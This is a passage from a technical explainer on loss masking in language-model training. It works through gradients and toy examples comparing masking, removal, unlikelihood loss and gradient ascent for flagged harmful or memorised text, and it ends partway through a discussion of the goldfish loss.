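# Loss masking as abstention from learning rather than active suppression

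## What a loss mask does and what it can be compared with

Loss masking is a way of training a language model on a text without teaching it to write certain parts of that text. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. To generate writing, a program picks a next word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, that contain insults, private details and instructions for making weapons. A developer who does not want a model to write such things can delete them from the collection, or leave them in and switch off the training signal at the unwanted words. In the second case, the model still receives those words as input, but training neither rewards nor penalises it for predicting them.

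A loss mask gives the model no training signal for a word, which is different from training the model to make the word less likely. The word's probability then depends on the rest of the training, which may lower it or leave it about the same.

### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, this example treats each word in "She called him a worthless idiot yesterday." as one token and the full stop as another. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After "She", the correct next token is "called", and after "She called", it is "him". The correct token at each step is the target, and the tokens before it are the context. The targets are therefore the same sentence shifted by one token. *Training a causal language model from scratch*, a course chapter from Hugging Face, the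 company behind a widely used library for language models, sets up the targets this way.

Suppose the model has read "She called him a". Its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens, but pretend that this one has three: "friend" with a logit of 2, "liar" with 1 and "worthless" with 0. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

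$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. So "friend" gets 66.5%, "liar" 24.5% and "worthless" 9.0%.

The next word in the sentence is "worthless". The cross-entropy loss at this step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, $-\ln 0.090 = 2.41$. Teaching notes from Calvin University call this quantity "surprise". The name fits because the loss would have been only 0.11 if the model had given "worthless" a probability of 90%.

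Training tries to reduce the loss using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number increases. Raising the logit of "worthless" from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.32, while raising the logit of "friend" by 0.1 instead increases the loss to 2.48. The model computes these logits using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training program therefore works backward through the layers to calculate the gradient for each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

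The model uses the same weights for every prediction, so a training update for one word in one sentence also shifts the probabilities of other words in other sentences. This is why a token that is masked from the loss can still become more or less likely.

### Where the mask falls

Suppose a classifier or person labels "worthless idiot" as a flagged span, meaning a run of tokens that the developer does not want the model to output. The loss mask drops those two tokens from the loss as targets but leaves them in the context.

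| The model has read | Target | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| She | called | counts |
| She called | him | counts |
| She called him | a | counts |
| She called him a | worthless | dropped |
| She called him a worthless | idiot | dropped |
| She called him a worthless idiot | yesterday | counts |
| She called him a worthless idiot yesterday | . | counts |

A masked position is one whose next token is a dropped target. The masked positions here are those of "a", a harmless word whose target is "worthless", and "worthless", whose target is "idiot". The position of "idiot" is not masked, although the word is half of the insult, because its target is "yesterday". The model learns to predict "yesterday" in the ordinary way, with the whole insult in its context.

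It is easy to misalign a loss mask by one token. If "worthless" and "idiot" are flagged in "She called him a worthless idiot yesterday", a programmer who drops the predictions made from the flagged words would lose "idiot" and "yesterday", but would still train the model at full strength to follow "She called him a" with "worthless". The standard tools help a little. In PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, a target with the value −100 contributes nothing to the gradient by default, and Hugging Face's library shifts the targets by one place inside the model. A developer can therefore copy the tokenized sentence, replace the flagged tokens in the copy with −100 and leave the alignment alone. Shifting the copy beforehand would misalign it, because the model shifts it again.

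As a formula the mask is a switch on each term of the loss. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, multiply the loss of each token by a weight of 0 or 1 before adding up. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the same thing as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i (1 - m_i)\,\ell_i$$

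where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on token $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens to drop. One side effect comes from the averaging. By default PyTorch divides the sum by the number of targets that still count, so in the example each surviving target carries a fifth of the sentence's loss where it would have carried a seventh. Across a large batch with few flagged tokens this hardly matters.

Masks of this kind were in use before they were applied to harmful text. Kosireddy and Lucas trace theirs to the 2023 paper on Llama 2, a model that Meta wanted to answer questions without learning to write them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks a single special token, so that the model responds to the token without being trained to produce it.

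Yuan and colleagues distinguish two roles that every token has in training, as a target that the model learns to predict and as context that it learns to use. A loss mask removes only the first. They tested this on errors, which behave differently from insults but are masked by the same mechanism. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with wrong words that fitted the preceding text, then masked the loss on those words. The mask repaired none of the damage to the model's predictions on clean text. The damage grew by 13% for GPT-2 and stayed level for SmolLM2. When they instead kept every loss and attached a mark to each wrong word, which later predictions could use, about 40% of the damage went away. Part of the mask's poor result may come from discarding a tenth of all targets, but the wrong words also stayed in the context, where they did most of their harm.

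Masking a token also saves almost no computation. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) reports no meaningful speed-up from dropping tokens at the loss, since the model must still process the full sequence forwards to predict and backwards to compute the gradient. In the backward pass, the gradient from "yesterday" flows through the model's internal representation of "worthless idiot" and shapes it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to train the representation of a masked word only to help predict the acceptable words that come later.

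### Four treatments of a flagged span

A developer who finds a flagged span has four basic options, which differ in the training signal at the flagged words and in whether the model reads those words.

| Treatment | Signal at the flagged targets | Does the model read the span? |
|---|---|---|
| Train normally | raises their probability | yes |
| Mask | none | yes |
| Remove | none | no |
| Penalise | lowers their probability | yes |

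Removing the two words leaves "She called him a yesterday", which would teach the model to put "yesterday" after "a". Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this by replacing each flagged token with a placeholder token and masking the loss on the placeholders. They describe a trade-off between masking and removal. Masking keeps the context coherent, but the model may build up useful representations of the flagged material. Removal guarantees that the model never reads the material, but it leaves holes in the text. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which is about keeping private data out of models, compares several settings in between: blocking the model's attention to the selected tokens, shrinking their share of the gradient, or discarding every example that contains one.

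Two papers give reasons to keep harmful text as context. Wang and colleagues argue that a model never exposed to toxic writing is bad at recognising and responding to it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses dangerous questions more precisely when it knows the dangerous answers. However, Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical text filtered out at the token level learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

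Wang and colleagues put three of the four treatments into one objective, which they call SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. Each token $x_i$ of a document $X$ carries a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token lies in a flagged span and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[(1 - l_i)\,\log p_i + l_i\, f(p_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to $x_i$ after reading all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole document. The label works as a switch. Unflagged tokens go through the first term, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Flagged tokens go through $f$, and the developer chooses $f$:

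- $f(p_i) = \log p_i$ treats flagged and unflagged tokens alike and gives back normal training.
- $f(p_i) = 0$ is the loss mask.
- $f(p_i) = \log(1 - p_i)$ is the unlikelihood loss, a penalty that grows with the probability of the flagged token. At the 9.0% that the toy model gave "worthless" it adds 0.09 to the loss. At 90% it would add 2.30.

In the example, the labels are 0 for every token except "worthless" and "idiot", so changing $f$ changes the loss only on those tokens. Removing those two tokens does not fit the formula, because it changes the context for later words.

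Abstention means giving no training signal at a position, while suppression means training that directly lowers the probability of a token there. A loss mask is abstention because the masked term is always zero and so has no gradient. The unlikelihood loss is suppression. Either can produce a model that seldom writes insults, so the model's output alone does not show which was used.

### Lower than what?

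The claim that masking lowers the probability of harmful text requires comparing the masked model with another model, and there are three natural choices. The starting model is the model before the training in question. The fully trained model was trained on the same data with no mask. The never-shown model was trained on the same data with the flagged text removed.

The apparent effect of a mask depends on which model the masked model is compared with. Suppose the starting model gives "worthless" a 3% chance after "She called him a". Further training on abusive forum posts raises this to 12% without a mask, leaves it at 3% with one, and lowers it to 2% if the developer removes the insults first. The masked model's probability is then nine points lower than the fully trained model's, the same as the starting model's, and one point higher than that of the model trained without the insults.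 Only the comparison with the fully trained model makes masking look like suppression, and that gap exists because training without a mask raised the probability.

Kosireddy and Lucas fine-tuned GPT-2 on company emails after planting an invented signature in 100 of them. When prompted with the first lines of the signature, the model trained without a mask completed it 100% of the time, and the masked model 0% of the time. But the signature belonged to a made-up person at a real university, so the original GPT-2 could hardly have produced it either. The masked model's 0% is therefore a drop from the fully trained model's rate, but most likely no change from the starting model's.

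An experiment's label for its baseline can also mislead. To study toxic text, Wang and colleagues took checkpoint 737, a saved intermediate version of the OLMo 1B model, and trained it further on a mix of ordinary data and Reddit posts. Their "Toxic Baseline", trained without a mask, is a fully trained model. Their "Low-risk Baseline", which got only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, is a never-shown model. Their "Control" is checkpoint 738, which the original developers trained on the original data, although the name suggests the starting model. It had as much further training as the others but no injected Reddit text, so it is a second kind of never-shown model. None of the five models they compare is checkpoint 737, so the comparison cannot show whether masking raised or lowered toxicity from its starting level.

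A fall below the starting model is stronger evidence of suppression than a fall below the fully trained one, but it is not proof. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about fictitious authors and masked the authors' names. The starting model used a name in 57.5% of its answers, mostly by copying it from the question, while the masked model used one in 4.1%. Normal fine-tuning also lowered the rate, to 34.3%, even though it rewarded the names. Some of the drop must come from something other than how the names were treated, such as the model picking up a new style of answer. The experiment had no never-shown model, which would have helped separate such effects from the effect of masking.

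When developers train from scratch, the starting model is not a useful baseline, because a network with random weights gives every token roughly the same tiny probability. Rathi and Radford instead compare with a model trained on unfiltered data. Their removal runs come close to a never-shown model but don't match it, because classifiers make mistakes. The masked model and the never-shown model both train normally on harmful text that the labelling fails to flag (label misses), so both learn some of what the fully trained model learns.

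## What the gradient equations predict for a masked position

Whether masked text becomes less likely depends on how training on the other words changes the model's predictions at the masked ones. A short calculation gives the direction of that change and, in simple cases, its size. It also shows how masking differs from the two penalties a developer might use instead.

### The training signal at the flagged word

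The toy model has read "She called him a" and gives "friend" 66.5%, "liar" 24.5% and "worthless" 9.0%. Write $t$ for the target. The cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -\ln p_t = -z_t + \ln \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The first term depends only on the target's own logit and falls by one for every unit that this logit rises. The second term depends on every logit. Its rate of change with $z_j$ is $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum, which is just the probability $p_j$. Together they give

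$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token (a "one-hot" list). If the target is "worthless", the gradient is +0.665 on "friend", +0.245 on "liar" and −0.910 on "worthless". Training moves each logit against its gradient, so "worthless" goes up and the other two go down. The three numbers add up to zero, as they do for any target.

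Under a loss mask, the gradient is exactly zero on every logit, whatever the probabilities are. If the developer instead replaced the flagged target with a harmless word such as "friend", training at that position would proceed normally and lower the logit for "worthless".

The unlikelihood loss on a flagged token $c$ is $-\ln(1-p_c)$. Raising the logit of $c$ raises $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, and raising the logit of another token $j$ lowers $p_c$ at the rate $p_c p_j$. The loss itself grows with $p_c$ at the rate $1/(1-p_c)$. Multiplying the rates gives

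$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{p_c\,p_j}{1-p_c}$$

A second penalty flips the sign of the normal loss, so training minimises $+\ln p_c$. This also reverses the signs of the gradient, which becomes $1-p_c$ on the flagged token and $-p_j$ on each of the others. Researchers usually call this gradient ascent because it climbs the loss that normal training descends. The four treatments compare as follows in the toy example.

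| Gradient when "worthless" comes next | friend | liar | worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | +0.665 | +0.245 | −0.910 |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikelihood loss | −0.066 | −0.024 | +0.090 |
| Negated log-likelihood | −0.665 | −0.245 | +0.910 |

A positive entry means that the logit falls. Both penalties lower the logit of "worthless", but negated log-likelihood pushes it down ten times harder than unlikelihood. The gap widens as the word becomes less likely, because the unlikelihood gradient shrinks toward 0 while the negated log-likelihood gradient grows toward 1. At a probability of 0.1%, the gradients on the flagged token are 0.001 for unlikelihood and 0.999 for negated log-likelihood.

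### Two kinds of penalty

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models from repeating themselves. At each step, it keeps the normal loss on the true next word and adds a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, on words that appeared earlier in the text. In a second version, the model writes its own continuation and the penalty applies to any repeated run of words. With normal training on Wikipedia text, 43% of the four-token sequences in a 16-layer model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Fine-tuning with the second version cut that to 13%, and combining the two versions cut it to 5%. The combination increased perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) from 24.6 to 25.4.

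The unlikelihood gradient pushes a penalised word's logit down by $(1+\alpha)p_c$. The penalty contributes $\alpha p_c$, and the ordinary loss contributes the remaining $p_c$ because it lowers every token that did not come next. So ordinary training on a harmless word pushes every other word's logit down by as much as an unlikelihood penalty of weight 1 would at that position. However, the penalty acts at the flagged word itself, while ordinary training lowers a word only at positions with a different target.

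When a span is flagged, the penalised token is also the true next token, so the normal loss is not applied alongside the penalty and no replacement is specified. The gradient step raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used the negated log-likelihood as a penalty while training models from scratch. They applied it to the training tokens that contributed most to toxic output, up to 2% of all tokens, and gave it the same weight as the normal loss on the rest. This kind of penalty is also common in unlearning (training a finished model to forget something), and most of the analysis of its faults comes from that work.

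*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) shows that the suppression objective has no bound as the flagged token's probability approaches zero, and that training can keep improving it by lowering that token's logit or raising the others. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the model can drift from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps. In that paper's tests, the model soon produced gibberish. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes this excessive unlearning to a factor of $1/p_c$, which puts the most weight on tokens the model has already unlearned.

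The proposed repairs have gradients equal or close to that of the unlikelihood loss. In *CE-U*, Yang (2025) copies the model's logits, sets the flagged token's logit in the copy to minus infinity, and trains the model towards the resulting probabilities, which are zero for the flagged token and $p_j/(1-p_c)$ for every other token. The gradient is the model's probability minus this target. This equals $p_c$ on the flagged token and $-p_c p_j/(1-p_c)$ on the others, exactly as in the unlikelihood gradient. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* suggests weighting each token's term by the model's confidence in that token. In the simplest case, where the weight is $p_c$ itself, the result is the unlikelihood gradient multiplied by $1-p_c$, which is nearly the same when the flagged token is unlikely.

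### How training elsewhere reaches the masked position

In this section, A is the masked position and B is some unmasked position. The last step of a language model computes logits from the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each token $v$ has its own list of weights $w_v$, called its output vector. The token's logit at A is the dot product $w_v \cdot h_A$, where $h_A$ is the hidden state at A. This dot product is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. A dot product is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

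Suppose that training updates only these output vectors and leaves the hidden states alone. The loss at B has the gradient $p_v(B) - y_v(B)$ on the logit of $v$, and that logit changes with $w_v$ in proportion to $h_B$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore adds $\eta\,(y_v(B)-p_v(B))\,h_B$ to the output vector. The logit at A uses the same vector, so it changes too:

$$\Delta z_v(A) = \eta\,(h_A \cdot h_B)\,\bigl(y_v(B) - p_v(B)\bigr)$$

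The overlap $h_A \cdot h_B$ measures how similarly the model represents the two contexts. The last factor is the gap between what came next at B and what the model predicted there. A full pass of training sums this expression over every unmasked position in the data.

If the model represents the two contexts as unrelated, their overlap is zero, and training on the unmasked context doesn't change the predictions at the masked position A. For example, training on the word after "Preheat the oven to" would have little effect on the probability of an insult after "She called him a". The masked word then keeps its probability from the starting model, so masking is pure abstention.

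If the contexts are related and B continues harmlessly, $y_v(B)$ is 0 for the harmful word and its logit at A falls. If B continues with the harmful word because the labelling missed it there, $y_v(B)$ is 1 and the logit rises, so the model learns a word that the mask was meant to keep out of the loss.

The same structure holds when training updates every weight. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use it to study how learning one example changes the predictions on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it as a product of three parts:

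$$\Delta \log p(A) \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(A)\; \mathcal{K}(A,B)\; \mathcal{G}(B)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the logits at B, which is $p - y$ for normal training. $\mathcal{K}$ is a similarity measure that gives, for each pair of tokens, how strongly a push on one token's logit at B moves the other's logit at A through all the weights they share. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, allowing for the softmax. When only the output vectors learn, $\mathcal{K}$ reduces to the single number $h_A \cdot h_B$, applied to each token separately, which gives the simple formula above. Other positions affect a masked position through $\mathcal{K}$, but the masked position never supplies a $\mathcal{G}$ of its own.

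### A worked example

In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens. Position A follows "She called him a", and the next token, "worthless", is masked. Position B follows "He introduced her as a", and the next token is "friend". At both positions the model gives "friend" a probability of 0.5, the harmful "worthless" 0.2, "genius" 0.2 and "hero" 0.1. The hidden states at A and B have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8. The learning rate is 0.5, far higher than in practice, so that one step has a visible effect.

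The gaps at B are $1-0.5 = 0.5$ for "friend" and −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1 for the other tokens. Multiplying these gaps by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ gives the changes in the logits at A.

| Token at A | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend | +0.20 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| worthless | −0.08 | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| genius | −0.08 | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| hero | −0.04 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

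The probability of the harmful word, "worthless," has dropped from 0.2 to about 0.172, although the model received no signal at A. A little over half of the drop comes from the word's own logit, which fell by 0.08. The rest comes from the softmax denominator, which rose by 7.6% because the term for "friend" grew by more than the other terms shrank.

"Genius" started at the same probability as "worthless" and fell by the same amount, so the fall has little to do with "worthless" being harmful. In this example, the harmful word still gets the downward push that applies to every word that does not appear, but the mask removes the only thing that would have offset it, the upward push the word gets when it does appear.

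The size of the effect depends heavily on the overlap. With an overlap of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same step lowers "worthless" only from 0.2 to 0.196, and with zero overlap it stays at 0.2.

If the labelling misses an insult and B continues with "worthless", the gap for that word is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, its logit at A rises by 0.32, and its probability goes from 0.2 to 0.285. One missed insult raises the logit by as much as four harmless continuations lower it. This ratio grows as the word gets rarer. At a probability of 0.01, the gap is 0.99 for a miss and −0.01 for a harmless continuation, so one miss offsets 99 harmless continuations.

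Suppose that the hidden states at A and B are identical and that the harmful word follows in one of every five trained cases. When the word's probability is 0.2, a fifth of the steps push its logit up by 0.8 units and four fifths push it down by 0.2. Each push averages 0.16 per step, so they cancel. The average push is upward below 0.2 and downward above it, so in the long run the probability at the masked position settles at 0.2, the harmful word's frequency among the trained cases.

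If twenty of a hundred sentences that share this context continue with the insult, a model trained without a mask settles near a 20% probability of predicting it. If the labelling catches eighteen of the twenty, the loss covers 82 continuations, two of them harmful, and the probability settles near 2.4%. With perfect labelling it approaches zero. A never-shown model, trained without the eighteen flagged sentences, learns from the same 82 continuations, so in this simplified calculation it reaches the same probability as the masked model. The starting model's predictions don't affect these results, because enough training in the same context overwrites them.

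### The same position with a penalty

An unlikelihood step at A itself, with the same learning rate, lowers the logit of "worthless" by 0.1 and raises the logits of "friend" by 0.0625, "genius" by 0.025 and "hero" by 0.0125. The probability of "worthless" falls from 0.2 to 0.1775, a smaller drop than when A was masked and the model trained on one harmless continuation at a neighboring position.

The treatments produce different results when the steps are repeated. The table shows the probability of "worthless" at A. In the second row, "friend" follows at B every time.

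| Training | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at A, training only in unrelated contexts | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Mask at A, harmless continuation at B, overlap 0.8 | 0.172 | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| Unlikelihood loss at A | 0.1775 | 0.084 | 0.012 |
| Negated log-likelihood at A | 0.122 | 0.00006 | practically 0 |

Masking with a related harmless context lowers the harmful word's probability in much the same way as the unlikelihood loss, because in both the gradient on that word is proportional to its probability. As the word gets rarer, the gradient shrinks, and from then on the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

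The negated log-likelihood lowers the word's probability to about one in 15,000 within ten steps, and each further step cuts it by more than half. It also distorts the rest of the prediction. The penalty raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, so "friend", the most likely of the other tokens, goes from 50% to 98%, which no text in the example supports.

The resemblance between the second and third rows depends on how much related harmless text the data contains. An unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the flagged word wherever a flagged span occurs, whereas a mask lowers it only if the data contains similar contexts that continue differently. Such contexts may be rare for some kinds of harmful text. For example, an abusive forum thread might lead to insults much more often than to anything else, and a step-by-step description of something dangerous might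 not closely resemble any harmless text.

### Words that are never a counted target

Some words occur only inside flagged spans. A racial slur might be one, if the labelling catches every use. The loss never counts such a word as a target, so $y_v(B)$ is 0 at every unmasked position. Every term in the sum over the training data therefore pushes the word's logit down at B by an amount proportional to $p_v(B)$.

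Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, studied words that come close to this situation. They split the gradient on a rare token's output vector $w_r$ into three sums:

$$\nabla_{w_r} = \sum_{\text{target is } r}(p_r - 1)\,h \;+ \sum_{\text{target is not rare}} p_r\,h \;+ \sum_{\text{target is another rare token}} p_r\,h$$

The first sum pulls the vector towards the hidden states where the token belongs, and the second and third push it away from those where another token belongs. The first sum has many terms for a common token, a few for a rare one, and none for a token that the mask always drops.

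To find which part of the gradient hurt rare tokens, researchers trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia text and switched off parts of the gradient for the rarest fifth of the vocabulary. Perplexity on rare tokens was 814 with the full gradient and 645 with only the push from other rare tokens switched off. Switching off the push from non-rare contexts brought it to roughly a tenth of that. So most of the model's trouble with rare words came from the many positions where the right answer was an ordinary word.

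Scaling down the push according to how rare the token was gave similar results. In a separate comparison, this reduced perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. The model also used 345 different rare tokens instead of 91, compared with 300 in human text. These tokens still had some pull. When Yu and colleagues removed both pull and push by freezing the rare vectors at their random starting values, rare-token perplexity was above 3,000. An always-masked word keeps the push but loses the pull, so it should be learned less well than any word in their experiments.

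According to the formula, a push at B lowers the word's logit at A only if the two hidden states overlap positively. In practice, the hidden states of most contexts seem to overlap this way. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched released models for under-trained tokens, meaning vocabulary entries that hardly occur in the training data. They expected all untrained tokens to receive similar updates, which move their output vectors away from the average hidden state, and they used that shared direction to detect them. They interpret this movement as a way for the model to give very negative logits to tokens that are never the correct prediction. In the OLMo v1.7 model, whose training data is open, their indicators tracked how often a token appeared in training across ten orders of magnitude. This is consistent with a balance of pull and push that shifts gradually with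 frequency.

The model never read most of those tokens, whereas it does read masked words. One of Land and Bartolo's cases is closer to masking. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a marker that opens each text, so the model reads it constantly but never has to predict it. Land and Bartolo found clear signs that training had used the marker, yet the highest probability Jamba gave it as output was about $10^{-8}$, even under prompts built to make the model repeat it. Jamba's output probabilities are unusually extreme in general, so this figure should be treated with some caution. Still, the marker shows how low a token's probability can fall without any penalty when training uses the token only as context.

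Harmful meaning rarely depends on a single word like "worthless", which also appears in harmless sentences about coins and contracts. "You are a waste of space" consists of six common words, and the model is often trained to predict each of them in unmasked text. Even if the insult is masked wherever it occurs, "a waste of time" still raises the probability of "of" after "a waste", and "the piano is a waste of space" still raises the probability of "space" after "a waste of". The probability of the insult is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the ones before. It falls only if some of those fall, and harmless sentences keep most of them from falling.

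The equations predict that a slur will become very unlikely everywhere, unless the labels miss some uses and training on those raises its probability. The probability of an insult in plain words should move with that of the general language around it, and may stay where it was. Dangerous technical instructions probably behave like the plain insult, since ordinary chemistry or biology text uses most of the same vocabulary.

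### Other things that move a masked position

The example froze the hidden states, but in real training an update at B changes weights in every layer, so it alters $h_A$ as well as the output vectors. The $\mathcal{K}$ in Ren's formula is then a full table with entries for pairs of tokens. In the simple model, only the gap for "worthless" at B could move the logit of "worthless" at A. In the full model, a sentence that ends in "useless", if the labelling leaves it unmasked, can also raise the logit of "worthless", because the lower layers represent the two words similarly. Masking a fixed list of words does not prevent this.

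Attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words) adds a more direct route for later words to affect a masked position. In a standard transformer, the hidden state after the last layer is used only for the prediction at its own position, so at a masked position it receives no gradient. The states in the layers below do receive a gradient, from every later word that attends to them. In the earlier example sentence, training on "yesterday" therefore still changes the lower-layer states at the masked position of "worthless", which changes the prediction for "idiot" in a direction that the simple formula cannot give.

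Some models also use the same vectors for reading a token and for predicting it. Land and Bartolo list GPT-2 and Google's Gemma among them. In these models, what they learn from reading a masked slur directly changes the vector that sets the slur's logit.

With most optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into weight changes, a batch made up only of masked targets would still move the weights. This is because most optimisers add momentum, which applies part of the previous steps' movement again. With a typical momentum setting of 0.9, a gradient produces a further push of 90% of its size on the next step and 81% on the one after.

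Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients for that weight. The push in the table fades because the gradient on the output vector of a never-counted word shrinks with the word's probability. Adam partly scales this gradient back up, so the probability may fall faster and further than under plain gradient descent.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, whatever the data. If it shrank all the output vectors by 10% and nothing else changed, every logit in the example would shrink by 10%, the probabilities would move closer together, and "worthless" would go from 0.2 to 0.208. The effect is larger for a word with a very negative logit, so decay counteracts the updates that push such words' probabilities toward zero. Land and Bartolo found that developers apply it differently. The first OLMo used none, version 1.7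 applied it to the token vectors, and the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models applied it only to weights that the current batch used. This difference alone could give two models with the same mask and data different probabilities for a masked word.

### How far to trust the simple model

The formula for one step is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect as proportional to the learning rate. It ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes out as an explicit error term. In the worked example, the harmful word's log-probability falls by 0.144 under the approximation and by 0.153 when calculated exactly. At practical learning rates, the error in a single step is negligible. Over many steps, the larger problem is that the overlap between contexts changes.

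*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that $\mathcal{K}$, the similarity between two examples, stays almost constant only for very wide networks that are suitably initialised and trained with very small learning rates. Otherwise, it changes as the network's features change. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a weaker condition, which Ren and Sutherland checked for language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

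The equations are harder to rely on in pretraining than in fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) analyzes a three-layer linear network in which the pretraining step changes the hidden layers enough to alter the features the network computes. In the fine-tuning steps that follow, the changes to the hidden layers are too small to matter if the network is wide. The example is much simpler than a language model, but it suggests that the equations should work well for a short fine-tuning run, where the overlaps exist before training starts and one could in principle measure them.

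When a model is trained from scratch with a mask, the same training also determines the overlaps. The network starts with random weights, so it does not yet treat "She called him a" and "He introduced her as a" as alike. Whether it learns to depends on the data and on the mask, since the masked targets no longer help teach the model which contexts lead to insults. A hostile and a friendly context that normal training would have separated might stay closer together in the masked model. The friendly one would then have more influence on the hostile one, making the insult less likely than the example implies. The size of this effect is hard to estimate without training the models.

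Finally, the formula describes one prediction at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token of the answer because whole sequences are more complicated. To write an insult, a model might have to produce "worthless" and then "idiot". Both positions are masked, but the context for the second already contains half an insult, and harmless continuations of that context are much rarer in the data. If the model does write the first word, the rest of the phrase may be almost as likely as it was in the starting model. Masking could therefore make a model much less likely to start an insult unprompted but change little about how it finishes one that a user has begun.

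## Experiments with memorised text

If training on other text sets the probability of a masked token, the simplest test is to mask words that the model can learn almost nothing about from other text, such as the exact wording of a long passage. A model can learn the style of encyclopaedia articles and many of their facts from the rest of the web, but a particular run of 200 words usually occurs only in one article and its copies. If a mask drops some of those words from the loss in every copy, the model has to guess them.

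Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it writes out the rest word for word. Such copying can breach copyright or expose private details. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss mask called the goldfish loss to prevent it.

### The goldfish loss

The goldfish loss drops about one token in every $k$, whatever the token means. For a passage of $L$ tokens it is

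$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

This is an ordinary loss mask. Here $P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it, $G_i$ is 1 if token $i$ counts toward the loss and 0 if it is dropped, and $|G|$ is the number of counted tokens.

A toy calculation from the same paper shows why masking some of the tokens is enough to make an exact copy of a long passage unlikely. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each correct next token a probability $p$. The chance of sampling $n$ correct tokens in a row is $p^n$, which is 77.4% for $p = 0.999$ and $n = 256$. If training masked one token in three, the model still gives $p$ to the trained tokens but gives the masked ones only $q$, the probability it reaches "due to generalization". The chance of a perfect copy is then $p^{2n/3}q^{n/3}$, or 1.06% for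 $q = 0.95$. Over 16 tokens the difference is much smaller, 98.4% against 75.3%, because the effect compounds with length.

The result depends mostly on $q$. If other text let the model guess the masked tokens 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect copy of 256 tokens would be 36%. At a $q$ of 50%, it would be practically zero. The mask doesn't change $q$, so the goldfish loss prevents copying only to the extent that other text leaves the masked tokens hard to guess.

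### Masking every copy the same way

Popular passages appear on the web many times, and a masked token stays unlearned only if the mask drops it in every copy. One unmasked copy trains the model to produce the missing word, much as an insult that the labels miss trains it to produce that insult. The method of choosing which tokens to mask therefore matters a lot.

The simplest choice is a static mask, which drops every $k$th token from the loss, counting from the start of the training sequence. This fails when a news article appears on two sites with headers of different lengths, because the mask then drops different words from each copy. Dropping each token at random with probability $1/k$ fails even when the copies are identical, because each pass drops different words and the model eventually trains on all of them. Hans and colleagues measured slightly more memorisation with the random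 mask than with the other two.

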